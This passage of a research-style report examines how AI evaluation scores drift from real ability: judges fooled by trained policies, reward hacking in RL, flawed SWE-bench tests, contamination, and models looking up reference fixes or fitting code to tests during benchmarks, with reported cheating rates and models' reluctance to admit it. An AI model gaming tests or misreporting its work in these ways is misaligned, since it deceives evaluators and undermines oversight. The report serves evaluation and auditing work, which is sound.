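Completely hiding the proposed answer from the judge worked about as well. On the full test set, the judge then accepted 97% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, which by the identity leaves a gap of well under one point. When Zhou used this blind verdict as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented the inflation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed flat.

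This success depends on a judge that can do the task. The same 4B model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only 21% as a policy with its reasoning off, so its own solutions were a nearly complete answer key. On programming problems, Zhou found that committing first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, but narrowed it from 38 to 23 for an 8B judge.

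### How far these results reach

The models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, were far smaller than the leading commercial systems, and the largest gaps come from a setting that deliberately held the policy back. The programming experiment partly addresses the second limitation, because its 1.7B model reasoned freely. The model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and hidden unit tests served as the key. The gap was 20 points for a single program and 59 points when the judge chose the best of the 16. The share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

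The gap also depended heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions. When a Llama judge chose from the same programs, the gap was −11 points under a strict prompt and +72 points under a lenient one. An audit result therefore applies only to the judge and prompt tested.

The most restrictive condition is that a program must be able to check the task's answer. Essays, advice and most office work do not meet this condition. Commit-first judging in this form has the same requirement. Other kinds of evidence can replace the answer key, but each still requires ground truth at some point.

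### Reading logged trajectories

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a 4B model trained to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. Its reward added up separate scores for a correct answer and for good habits, such as basing the answer on retrieved text and avoiding wasted searches. By step 1,000 the reward stood at about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. The agent was getting points for good habits while answering fewer questions correctly. Verma later scaled the habit scores by how correct the answer was, and reports that this stopped the problem.

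A held-out answer key could detect the fall but not explain the wrong answers, so Verma logged each attempt as one line of data with its queries, retrieved documents, reward components, final answer and type of failure. On one set of questions, the agent mostly found the right text but extracted the answer imprecisely. On another set, about obscure people and places, the search missed the relevant page. Both failures lower accuracy, but stricter answer extraction would fix only the first.

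Logs can also reveal errors in the ground truth. In a sample entry, the agent searches for the capital of Burkina Faso and replies with a sentence that correctly names Ouagadougou. The reply gets an exact-match score of zero, apparently because the answer key contains only the city's name.

Verma says in hindsight that the log would have shown that the reward was failing, but the published figures give some reason for doubt. At step 1,000, when accuracy had already dropped, about 88% of answers counted as grounded in retrieved text and the agent made about one query per question. Both numbers look good, but they reflect behaviour that the reward encouraged. To detect the failure, an auditor would have had to read the transcripts or use measures that were not part of the reward.

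Checks against a key also need fixed settings and enough questions. One version of the agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on 500. In two later evaluations, each with 500 questions per dataset, its overall accuracy was 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma had not established why the results differed. Possible causes include different rules for extracting and matching answers. Verma recommends logging the scoring code's version with every result and keeping the full text of each answer, which lets an auditor rescore old attempts under one rule.

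### Executing a robot's predicted actions

For a robot, ground truth is what happens when it carries out an action. Developers can run fewer trials on the real robot by having one model generate a video of what a planned action would do and a reward model score the video. But the video may be wrong, for example by showing the gripper holding a cup that the real one would drop.

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, measured such errors by executing the same actions in a simulator. They collected 32,000 pairs of imagined videos and matching executions, and rated each execution from 0 to 1 with a formula that combined task progress, correct goal, handling, stability and safety. They then trained another model, the auditor, to estimate the risk that the reward model has badly overrated an action. In the training data, an action counted as overrated if its predicted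 rating was at least 0.58, its actual rating was at most 0.42, and the two differed by at least 0.20. The auditor uses the reward model's scores, their uncertainty and simple checks on the imagined video, so it can assess a new action before anyone executes it.

The practical test was choosing examples to train a robot policy. For each of 384 starting positions, the system could keep an existing action sequence or replace it with an alternative that the reward model scored higher. Kong and colleagues compared three rules for accepting a replacement, and separately trained policies on examples chosen by each rule:

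| Rule for accepting a replacement | Replacements | Worse than the original | Success of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted score | 310 | 219 (71%) | 74.23% |
| Also a minimum predicted advantage | 186 | 121 (65%) | 74.78% |
| Also approval by the auditor | 111 | 59 (53%) | 76.25% |

Policies trained only on the original sequences succeeded 73.25% of the time. Adding the auditor to the rule raised the success rate by about 1.5 percentage points compared with the rule alone, with an improvement in all three training runs. But more than half of the replacements the auditor approved were worse than what they replaced. It also rejected good replacements, keeping only 52 of the 91 improvements found with the reward model alone, and the average rating of the selected actions hardly changed.

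Some of the benefit might come from making fewer replacements. To test this, Kong and colleagues had several methods each pick 111 of the same 310 replacements. The auditor's picks included 53 that were worse than the original, compared with 64 for picks based on predicted advantage and an expected 78 for random picks. The auditor therefore added information about which scores to trust.

On a physical robot, the number of selected attempts that finished cleanly, for example without collisions, rose from 35 of 60 to 42 of 60. The reward model scored recordings of real movements here, so the test provides no evidence about errors in imagined videos.

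### Rubrics fitted to outcomes

Test environments often make it possible to check outcomes that nobody can safely check in live use. In a simulated airline, the database shows whether an agent changed a booking, but it would make no sense to issue a real refund just to grade an agent. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) presents RubricForge, which uses outcomes from the test environment to write better instructions for a judge.

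The system starts from a general-purpose grading rubric. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, applies the rubric to trajectories with known outcomes. The system then shows a model the cases that the judge got wrong, together with their true outcomes, and asks for a revised rubric. After repeated rounds, it freezes the version that agrees best with a separate validation set. The judge's weights never change, and anyone can read the resulting criteria.

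Quinn and colleagues used 85 customer-service trajectories to revise the rubric, 26 to choose a version and 62 to test it. The test set contained 52 failures and 10 successes. The judge passed 6 of the failures with the fitted rubric and 9 with the general one. That is a third fewer, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as roughly half as many. The two rubrics gave different verdicts on only three cases, and the fitted rubric was right on all three. If each disagreement were a coin toss, all three would favour the same rubric a quarter of the time, so the difference could easily be chance.

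In one of the three cases, the booking system returned an error about the payment amount, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The judge passed the agent with the general rubric and failed it with the fitted one. But the main criterion it cited was successful authentication, when the actual problem was the payment. Readable criteria make a verdict easier to check, but the stated reason can still be wrong.

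Both versions of the judge accepted only 2 of the 10 real successes. With the fitted rubric, 8 trajectories passed, and 6 of them were failures. The pass rate (13%) was still close to the true success rate (16%) because the false passes nearly offset the rejected successes, as with the web-agent judge. On a shopping benchmark, the fitted rubric helped even less, reducing false passes from 23 to 22 among 47 failures. It ranked the purchases somewhat better, but its scores were further from the true scores.

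Quinn and colleagues did not train an agent against the frozen rubric. The judge still reads a finished trajectory and decides whether it looks successful, the kind of judgement that models learned to exploit through self-play in Zhou's experiments. A developer who wanted to use the rubric as a training reward would need new labelled outcomes to audit it, because the original ones had already influenced the judge.

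## Why benchmark scores rise without matching ability

A coding benchmark grades programs by running tests on them, so a model can't raise its score by persuading a judge. The score can still differ from the model's ability for three reasons. Faulty test items can raise or lower it, since some accept wrong work and others reject correct work. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, raises it. Prohibited shortcuts during the test, such as looking up the published solution, also raise it. To find these problems, an auditor has to examine the test items, what the model can recite from memory, and the record of what it did during the test.

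The best-documented case comes from software engineering. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark in model announcements, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July, it withdrew that recommendation.

### How SWE-bench builds and grades a task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, such as a bug report, that the project's developers have resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The developers' own patch, called the gold patch, is the reference solution.

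Hidden tests then grade the model's patch. *UTBoost* (2025), a study of these tests, describes two types. One type fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The other passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

Developers wrote most of the tests in SWE-bench to check one particular fix, not to grade other people's solutions. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers screen 1,699 tasks, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

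### Tests that reject correct work

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found material flaws in at least 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 26 they checked for something the task did not mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

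The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited problems, not to all 500 tasks. OpenAI chose those problems because a model often failed them, and tests that reject correct work are one cause of such failures. The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the full set, which would be the overall rate if the 362 unaudited problems were all sound. Few of those 362 are likely to have tests that reject most correct solutions, since o3 solved them consistently, but some could easily have tests that accept wrong work.

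Flaws of this kind lower scores. If no valid solution to the 82 problems could pass, a model working only from the task description could score at most 83.6%. The best model scored 80.9%, which would be close to that limit.

### Tests that accept wrong work

Auditors can look for lenient tests by trying to pass them with bad code. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the issue, then ran each passing patch and the gold patch on the same inputs to compare their behavior. For 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the tests accepted a patch from Claude Sonnet 4 that behaved differently from the gold patch. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure averaged 57.8% over three runs, so the result depends on the model writing the patches as well as the tests.

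A different result is not always wrong. With Sonnet 5.5, only 21.8% of tasks showed the difference on an input that the issue described. The 49 tasks came from just two projects, so these rates are not estimates for the full benchmark.

These rates measure how often the tests could let bad work through, not how often ordinary agents benefit. In a check of the leaderboard for DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, a model reviewer judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches wrong. Rajan also cites an audit called TestJack, which rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts on five benchmarks. The two checks covered different benchmarks and used different standards of proof, and the gap between them leaves the usual amount of inflation very uncertain. (Even a patch that fully solves the issue may not be one that the project's maintainers would accept.)

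### Contamination

For its February audit, OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the benchmark. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to elicit details that the tested model could have learned only in training. All three tested models reproduced the reference fix or exact task details for some problems. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and the reference fix, including line numbers. GPT-5 had seen the reference fixes and could have given hints, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest examples for leaks.

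This kind of probe can show that a model has seen a task, but not how much that raised its score. Better evidence of the size of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the task does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark. The total effect could be smaller than that, because some of the solutions may have been lucky guesses, or larger, because memory may also have helped on fair tasks.

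Testing models on new questions is another way to check for contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) mentions two benchmarks, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, that continuously collect new issues. If a model does much worse on issues that appeared after its training than on older issues of similar difficulty, contamination is a likely reason.

### How a model scored 80% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks

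Scale AI introduced SWE-Bench Pro in 2025 as a harder successor to SWE-bench. Its public set has 731 tasks from 11 projects, with written requirements meant to show the model what behavior the hidden tests check. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) calls the benchmark contamination-resistant and reports that the best models solved about 23% of its tasks, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified.

The best score on the public set then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, describes the audit that followed. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways. In one review, investigator agents examined the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%, with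 five engineers reviewing each task. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both counts could be too low.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified a single space but whose hidden test required two. If about 30% of tasks rejected valid work like this, the highest honest score would be about 70%, yet a model had scored 80.3%.

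Part of the answer is that some broken tasks are too easy. OpenAI counts low-coverage tests as broken because they check too little and let incomplete work pass. The agent-assisted review gave this as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers gave it in 9.4%. The remaining faults, such as over-strict tests and missing or misleading instructions, can make valid work fail:

| Review | Broken tasks | Low-coverage tests | Other faults | Highest score if other faults blocked all valid work |
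|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 27.4% | 4.1% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Engineers | 34.1% | 9.4% | 24.7% | 75.3% |

This raises the highest achievable score but does not fully explain the actual score. The best model still passed at least 26 to 36 tasks, depending on the review, that had a fault that could make valid work fail.

A model that passed an over-strict test could have done so by luck, since such a test rejects many correct solutions but accepts those that happen to match the specific behavior it checks for. The model could also have remembered or looked up the original fix (the "gold patch"), which passes every test, however unfair. Copying therefore earns points on tasks where an honest solution would fail. OpenAI's earlier probe found that contamination was rarer and less serious on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model recited a complete gold patch.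 Looking up the fix during the test turned out to be much more common.

### Looking up the answer during the test

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a June 2026 audit by Cursor, a company that sells an AI coding tool. A model read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without being told which had passed. It classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web and sometimes from the project's history stored with the task.

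Cursor then blocked both routes and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one percentage point.

Cursor has a commercial interest in this result because it sells a competing model and uses the post to promote its own benchmark, CursorBench, as less exposed to the problem. But its own model's score dropped the most, which does not help Cursor sell it. Scale AI found something similar in its own benchmark. According to Dan and colleagues, a leading model had copied the reference solution on 351 tasks it solved, and it still passed only 237 of them once it could no longer reach the code-hosting site GitHub.

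The share of copied passes is much larger than the score inflation they cause, because a model may look up a fix it could have written itself. In Cursor's audit, Opus 4.8 passed about 55% of all tasks with a retrieved fix (63% of 87.1%), but blocking retrieval lowered its score by only 14 points. It could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieval. In Scale AI's case, about two-thirds of the copied passes remained passes without copying. These are rough estimates, since results vary between runs and blocking the web also removes legitimate uses of it.

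Comparing scores across benchmarks can give early warning of an exploit. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the AI developer Poolside, describes one of the company's training runs, whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend. Other benchmarks showed no such jump, so the developers suspected an exploit and found one.

### Whether newer models cheat more

In late 2025, successful cheating seemed rare. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its records of several models attempting 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It found two tasks that o3 had solved by reading a newer version of the code and five that o4-mini had passed with code fitted to the tests.

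*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher rates of violations for later models. The researchers, all at Scale AI, used language models to judge 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly exploited the test or misrepresented its work, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, they compared models from the same company on tasks that all of them had passed. The share of tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

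Test settings, including internet access, differed between models, so the numbers do not isolate a change in the models' behaviour. Models that stop copying may also fail tasks and so drop out of the comparison. This explains little of Anthropic's improvement, because Fable 5 still had a violation rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that both it and Fable 5.1 passed.

The rate also depends on the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was only 13% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. *CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring cheating, also finds that results depend on how evaluators frame the task, which tools they allow, how the grader behaves and which software runs the agent.

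### What models report about their own cheating

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in its tests of cyber skills in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its explicit rules, that reaches the goal by an unintended route. The definition does not require an intent to deceive.

AISI had a language model read the record of each run. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the number of runs at 475 for each model and gives these rates of attempted cheating:

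| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs per model, chance could explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the difference between the highest and lowest rates. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed cases. The rates count both failed and successful attempts, so they don't measure how much cheating inflated scores. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and to its knowledge none of those results includes an undetected successful cheat.

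More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI infers that training methods strongly affect how often models cheat, which fits the steep drop that Luo and colleagues saw in the newest models.

When asked, the models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that models that had broken a specification to pass tests clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of cases.

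In those experiments, one sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in every model. Evaluators can't count on this elsewhere, because models cheated on AISI's tasks even though those also came with rules. Evaluators still need to read the transcripts, and people can disagree about what a transcript shows. When two of Luo's co-authors labelled 39 passing attempts as legitimate or not, they agreed on 34. But both gave most attempts the same label, so they would have agreed on most of them by chance, and their actual agreement was only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

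### How the scoring rule changed METR's result

Once evaluators detect cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. Three ways of scoring the same attempts gave very different results:

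| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, while counting it as success assumes that it could. Excluding the attempts where the model cheated avoids both assumptions, but doing so removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's tasks take people at most about a day, so the estimates from counting cheating as success and from excluding it both extend far beyond anything the model attempted.

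METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Cursor's experiment suggests that, where feasible, it is better to rerun the benchmark with the shortcut blocked. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% when every retrieved fix counted as a success, and would have scored about 32% if they had all counted as failures. It scored 73.0% when rerun with retrieval blocked, so both ways of counting were wrong for many tasks. A rerun directly tests what the model can do without the shortcut, provided that the evaluators have blocked every way of using it.

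### Scores on a repaired benchmark

Scale AI has since tried to fix SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of its 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. These changes affected 66% of the original benchmark. That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 30% because more than half of the repairs concerned the grading software or test environment. The most common fault in the tasks themselves was that the instructions omitted a requirement the tests checked, which accounted for 141 of the 480 tasks repaired or removed. Another 34 tasks, or 4.7% of the original benchmark, had tests that checked too little or the wrong details. That share is close to the 4.1% from OpenAI's agent-assisted review.

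When engineers rewrote an instruction, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch had to solve the new version. The team kept the change only if that solution passed the hidden tests. It also blocked internet access while the agents worked and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the environment.

Although the agents could no longer look up solutions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. The repairs explain part of these high scores. In a group of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every system tested on the old versions had failed the same 18. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. The original benchmark therefore had large errors in both directions, because faulty tasks hid real ability and looking up solutions inflated scores.

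The repaired scores may still be too high. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the original fixes predate the models, which may have memorised them. Rajan also found that 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the repaired version still accepted a wrong patch from a model that was deliberately trying to write one.

### Whether a flawed benchmark can still rank models

People who use benchmarks to choose between models may need only the correct ranking, which a flawed benchmark can still give if its flaws affect every model about equally. Suppose that a quarter of the tasks reject all valid work, and that two models can honestly solve 80% and 60% of tasks. They will score 60% and 45%, which are both too low but still rank the better model first.

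Contamination and shortcuts can reverse the ranking of models because they raise some scores more than others. If the weaker model in this example has also memorised the reference fixes for 30% of the tasks, spread evenly over the benchmark, its score rises to 61.5%, which is higher than the stronger model's.

Jain reports scores on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, for 18 combinations of model and effort setting. When Cursor blocked retrieval, the top three kept their order and no combination entered or left the top seven. Below them the order changed considerably. Composer 2.5 dropped from ninth to last, while Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting rose from fifteenth to eighth. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.76, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of the scores were less than a point apart, so part of the reordering may be noise.

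The Decoder reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied solutions. After the switch, OpenAI's Codex tool with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. This change in ranking is weaker evidence than Cursor's rerun because the two benchmarks may also test different skills.

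The reply is therefore reasonable for large differences between models that had similar access to the answers. It does not justify choosing one model over another because of a few points, and it doesn't apply when someone needs to know how capable a model is. For example, OpenAI uses benchmark results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for models with dangerous capabilities. A model's rank doesn't show whether it is over a danger threshold, because the top-ranked model can be well below the threshold and a lower-ranked one can be over it.

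## Checking scores against expert review and real outcomes

Even a repaired benchmark measures only what its tests check. Developers also need to be able to read and maintain the code, and no automatic test covers all of that. To find out how much accepted work is good enough, an auditor needs a reference check, which is a measurement of the target quantity made independently of the proxy and not used in training. The auditor can ask the developers who would have to maintain the code to review it or, for AI help in a laboratory, measure what people manage to do there.

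### Designing the check

The auditor gives reviewers a random sample of the work that passed the proxy metric, and they judge it by the standard that matters in practice. The share they reject estimates how much of the passing work falls short of that standard. The reviewers should not know who or what produced each item, since they may be harsher on work they believe a machine wrote.

The sample should also include work already known to be good, without marking it as such. Reviewers make mistakes and have different tastes, so they will reject some of it. Without this control, an auditor can't tell a strict reviewer from a weak model.

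Reviewers should also see some work that the proxy rejected. Suppose a test passes 60 of 100 answers, and reviewers accept 30 of those 60. The test looks 30 points too generous. If reviewers would also have accepted 10 of the 40 rejected answers, the true number of acceptable answers is 40, and the gap is 20 points.

### A first attempt with 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 followed only part of this design. It used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete each task. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% (±19 points) of its attempts. METR staff then read one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged none ready to use.

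Four of those 15 attempts had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had formatting problems, and one did not do the task correctly. The staff estimated that fixing each of the four would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a developer had needed for the whole task.

Finding no acceptable work among four passing attempts is weak evidence. If 40% of passing attempts were acceptable, a sample of four would still contain none about 13% of the time. The reviewers also knew they were reading an agent's work, and they did not grade any human work as a control.

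### Review by project maintainers

METR (2026) corrected most of this in a larger study, published in March. It recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. Two came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, which are three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged into their official code. The review covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

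The counts for each model add up to 265 AI-written changes that had passed the benchmark's tests, which leaves 31 that had failed. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and either accepted each change or asked for revisions, giving their main reason. METR did not tell them who had written each change, though they may have recognised some of the human-written ones or guessed from the style.

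Some of the conditions favoured the models. The researchers removed stray debugging files from the models' changes and told the maintainers not to insist on new tests, which all four passing attempts in the earlier study had lacked. The maintainers also could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, so the researchers told them that the changes had passed a test-based grader.

After adjustment for the reviewers' strictness, the benchmark scores were on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The difference looks larger when expressed as a time horizon. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, METR estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes from the tests and 8 minutes from the maintainers' decisions, though both figures are unstable because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

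### Why METR divided by 0.68

The maintainers accepted 68% of the human changes, although their projects had merged every one. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a score of 100% means that maintainers accepted the model's changes as often as the human ones. For example, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%. METR did not adjust the benchmark scores, because all the human changes pass the tests.

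Without the division, the average gap is 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the division.

If maintainers accept 68% of good changes and no bad ones, dividing the share of changes they accept by 0.68 gives the share that is good. This assumes that they reject good AI-written changes as often as good human ones. If they accepted some human changes because they recognised them, 68% is too high and the adjusted scores are too low. If they accepted 68% of good changes but also 10% of bad ones, a model with a 34% acceptance rate would have produced about 41% good changes, not 50%.

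The calculation also treats 68% as exact, but that rate is based on only 47 changes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. Across that range, a 34% acceptance rate would give an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than its standard error suggests, but even dividing by 0.54 would leave the average adjusted score about 15 points below the benchmark score.

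The maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being fit to merge. They rated about 85% of the human changes at 80% or more, so many of those they rejected needed only small revisions. When METR counted any change rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were again about half their benchmark scores.

### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers rejected changes mainly because the code did not properly fix the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written (for instance, it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions). The Decoder stressed that many rejections came from basic functional errors, not only from style.

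If a change passes the benchmark's tests without fixing the issue, the tests are inadequate, and better ones could catch the error. But there may be nothing wrong with the tests when code works and is merely hard to maintain. The mistake in that case is treating a pass as proof that a project could use the code.

In one comparison, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 60 with Claude Opus 4, but the share that maintainers accepted barely rose. Most of the additional passing changes were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than Anthropic's models.

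### Changes that failed the tests

The main analysis assumes that maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 such changes from 27 tasks. The tests had rejected valid work on only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%).

This check is limited because METR took the 31 changes from a pilot and a later check, not from a random sample. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 (3.7%) would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The models failed the tests on roughly 42% of tasks, so a rate of 3.7% would narrow the adjusted gap by about two points, and 19% would halve it. OpenAI's audit found faulty tests in at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks, which is a reason to take the higher rates seriously.

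### Whether the gap is widening

The adjusted acceptance rates rose by 9.6 points a year less than the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. A true difference of zero would be within two standard errors of that estimate, and the result changes with the choice of models and projects (standard errors in brackets):

| Changes included | Average gap (points) | Growth of the gap (points a year) |
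|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

The second row leaves out only GPT-5, which cuts the estimated growth by more than half. On scikit-learn, the gap appears to shrink. Every row has a gap, but METR itself says the evidence that it is widening is weak.

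### One attempt without feedback

Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, while human developers normally revise their work after a review. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. It concludes that a 60% score on the benchmark does not mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues on its own.

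The study also used only one agent set-up and part of one benchmark. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. The gap for current models could be larger or smaller, so subtracting 24 points from a new model's score would not reliably correct it.

### Written biology tests and a laboratory trial

Biosecurity researchers have mostly used written tests to estimate uplift, which is how much AI models would help an untrained person carry out dangerous laboratory work. One such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, novices using models scored 28%, and the latest models on their own scored 55% to 61%.

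Those figures suggest that novices using a model do worse than the model does alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found the same on several tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They still found that, on written and computer-based tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such help carries over to physical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups had the internet, and one also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on their own with harmless materials on five tasks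 that together resemble the production of a virus.

The participants knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their samples did not. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups together before the assessment.

The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed it, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, they estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

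They then did an unplanned analysis, pooling the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from 26% less likely to more than twice as likely. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, which suggests a modest benefit that the completion rates were too coarse to show.

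The two studies used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and the intervals for their estimates do not overlap. This is good evidence that uplift on written tasks overstates uplift in the laboratory. But the ratio of 4.16 to 1.42 does not measure by how much, because the participants, tasks and measures of success all differed.

### What the null result leaves open

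This trial is not enough to calibrate the written tests, because it provides a single, imprecise estimate of uplift for one generation of models. A similar test score therefore does not establish that another model would be of little help to a novice. Researchers would need trials with several generations to learn how uplift changes as test scores rise.

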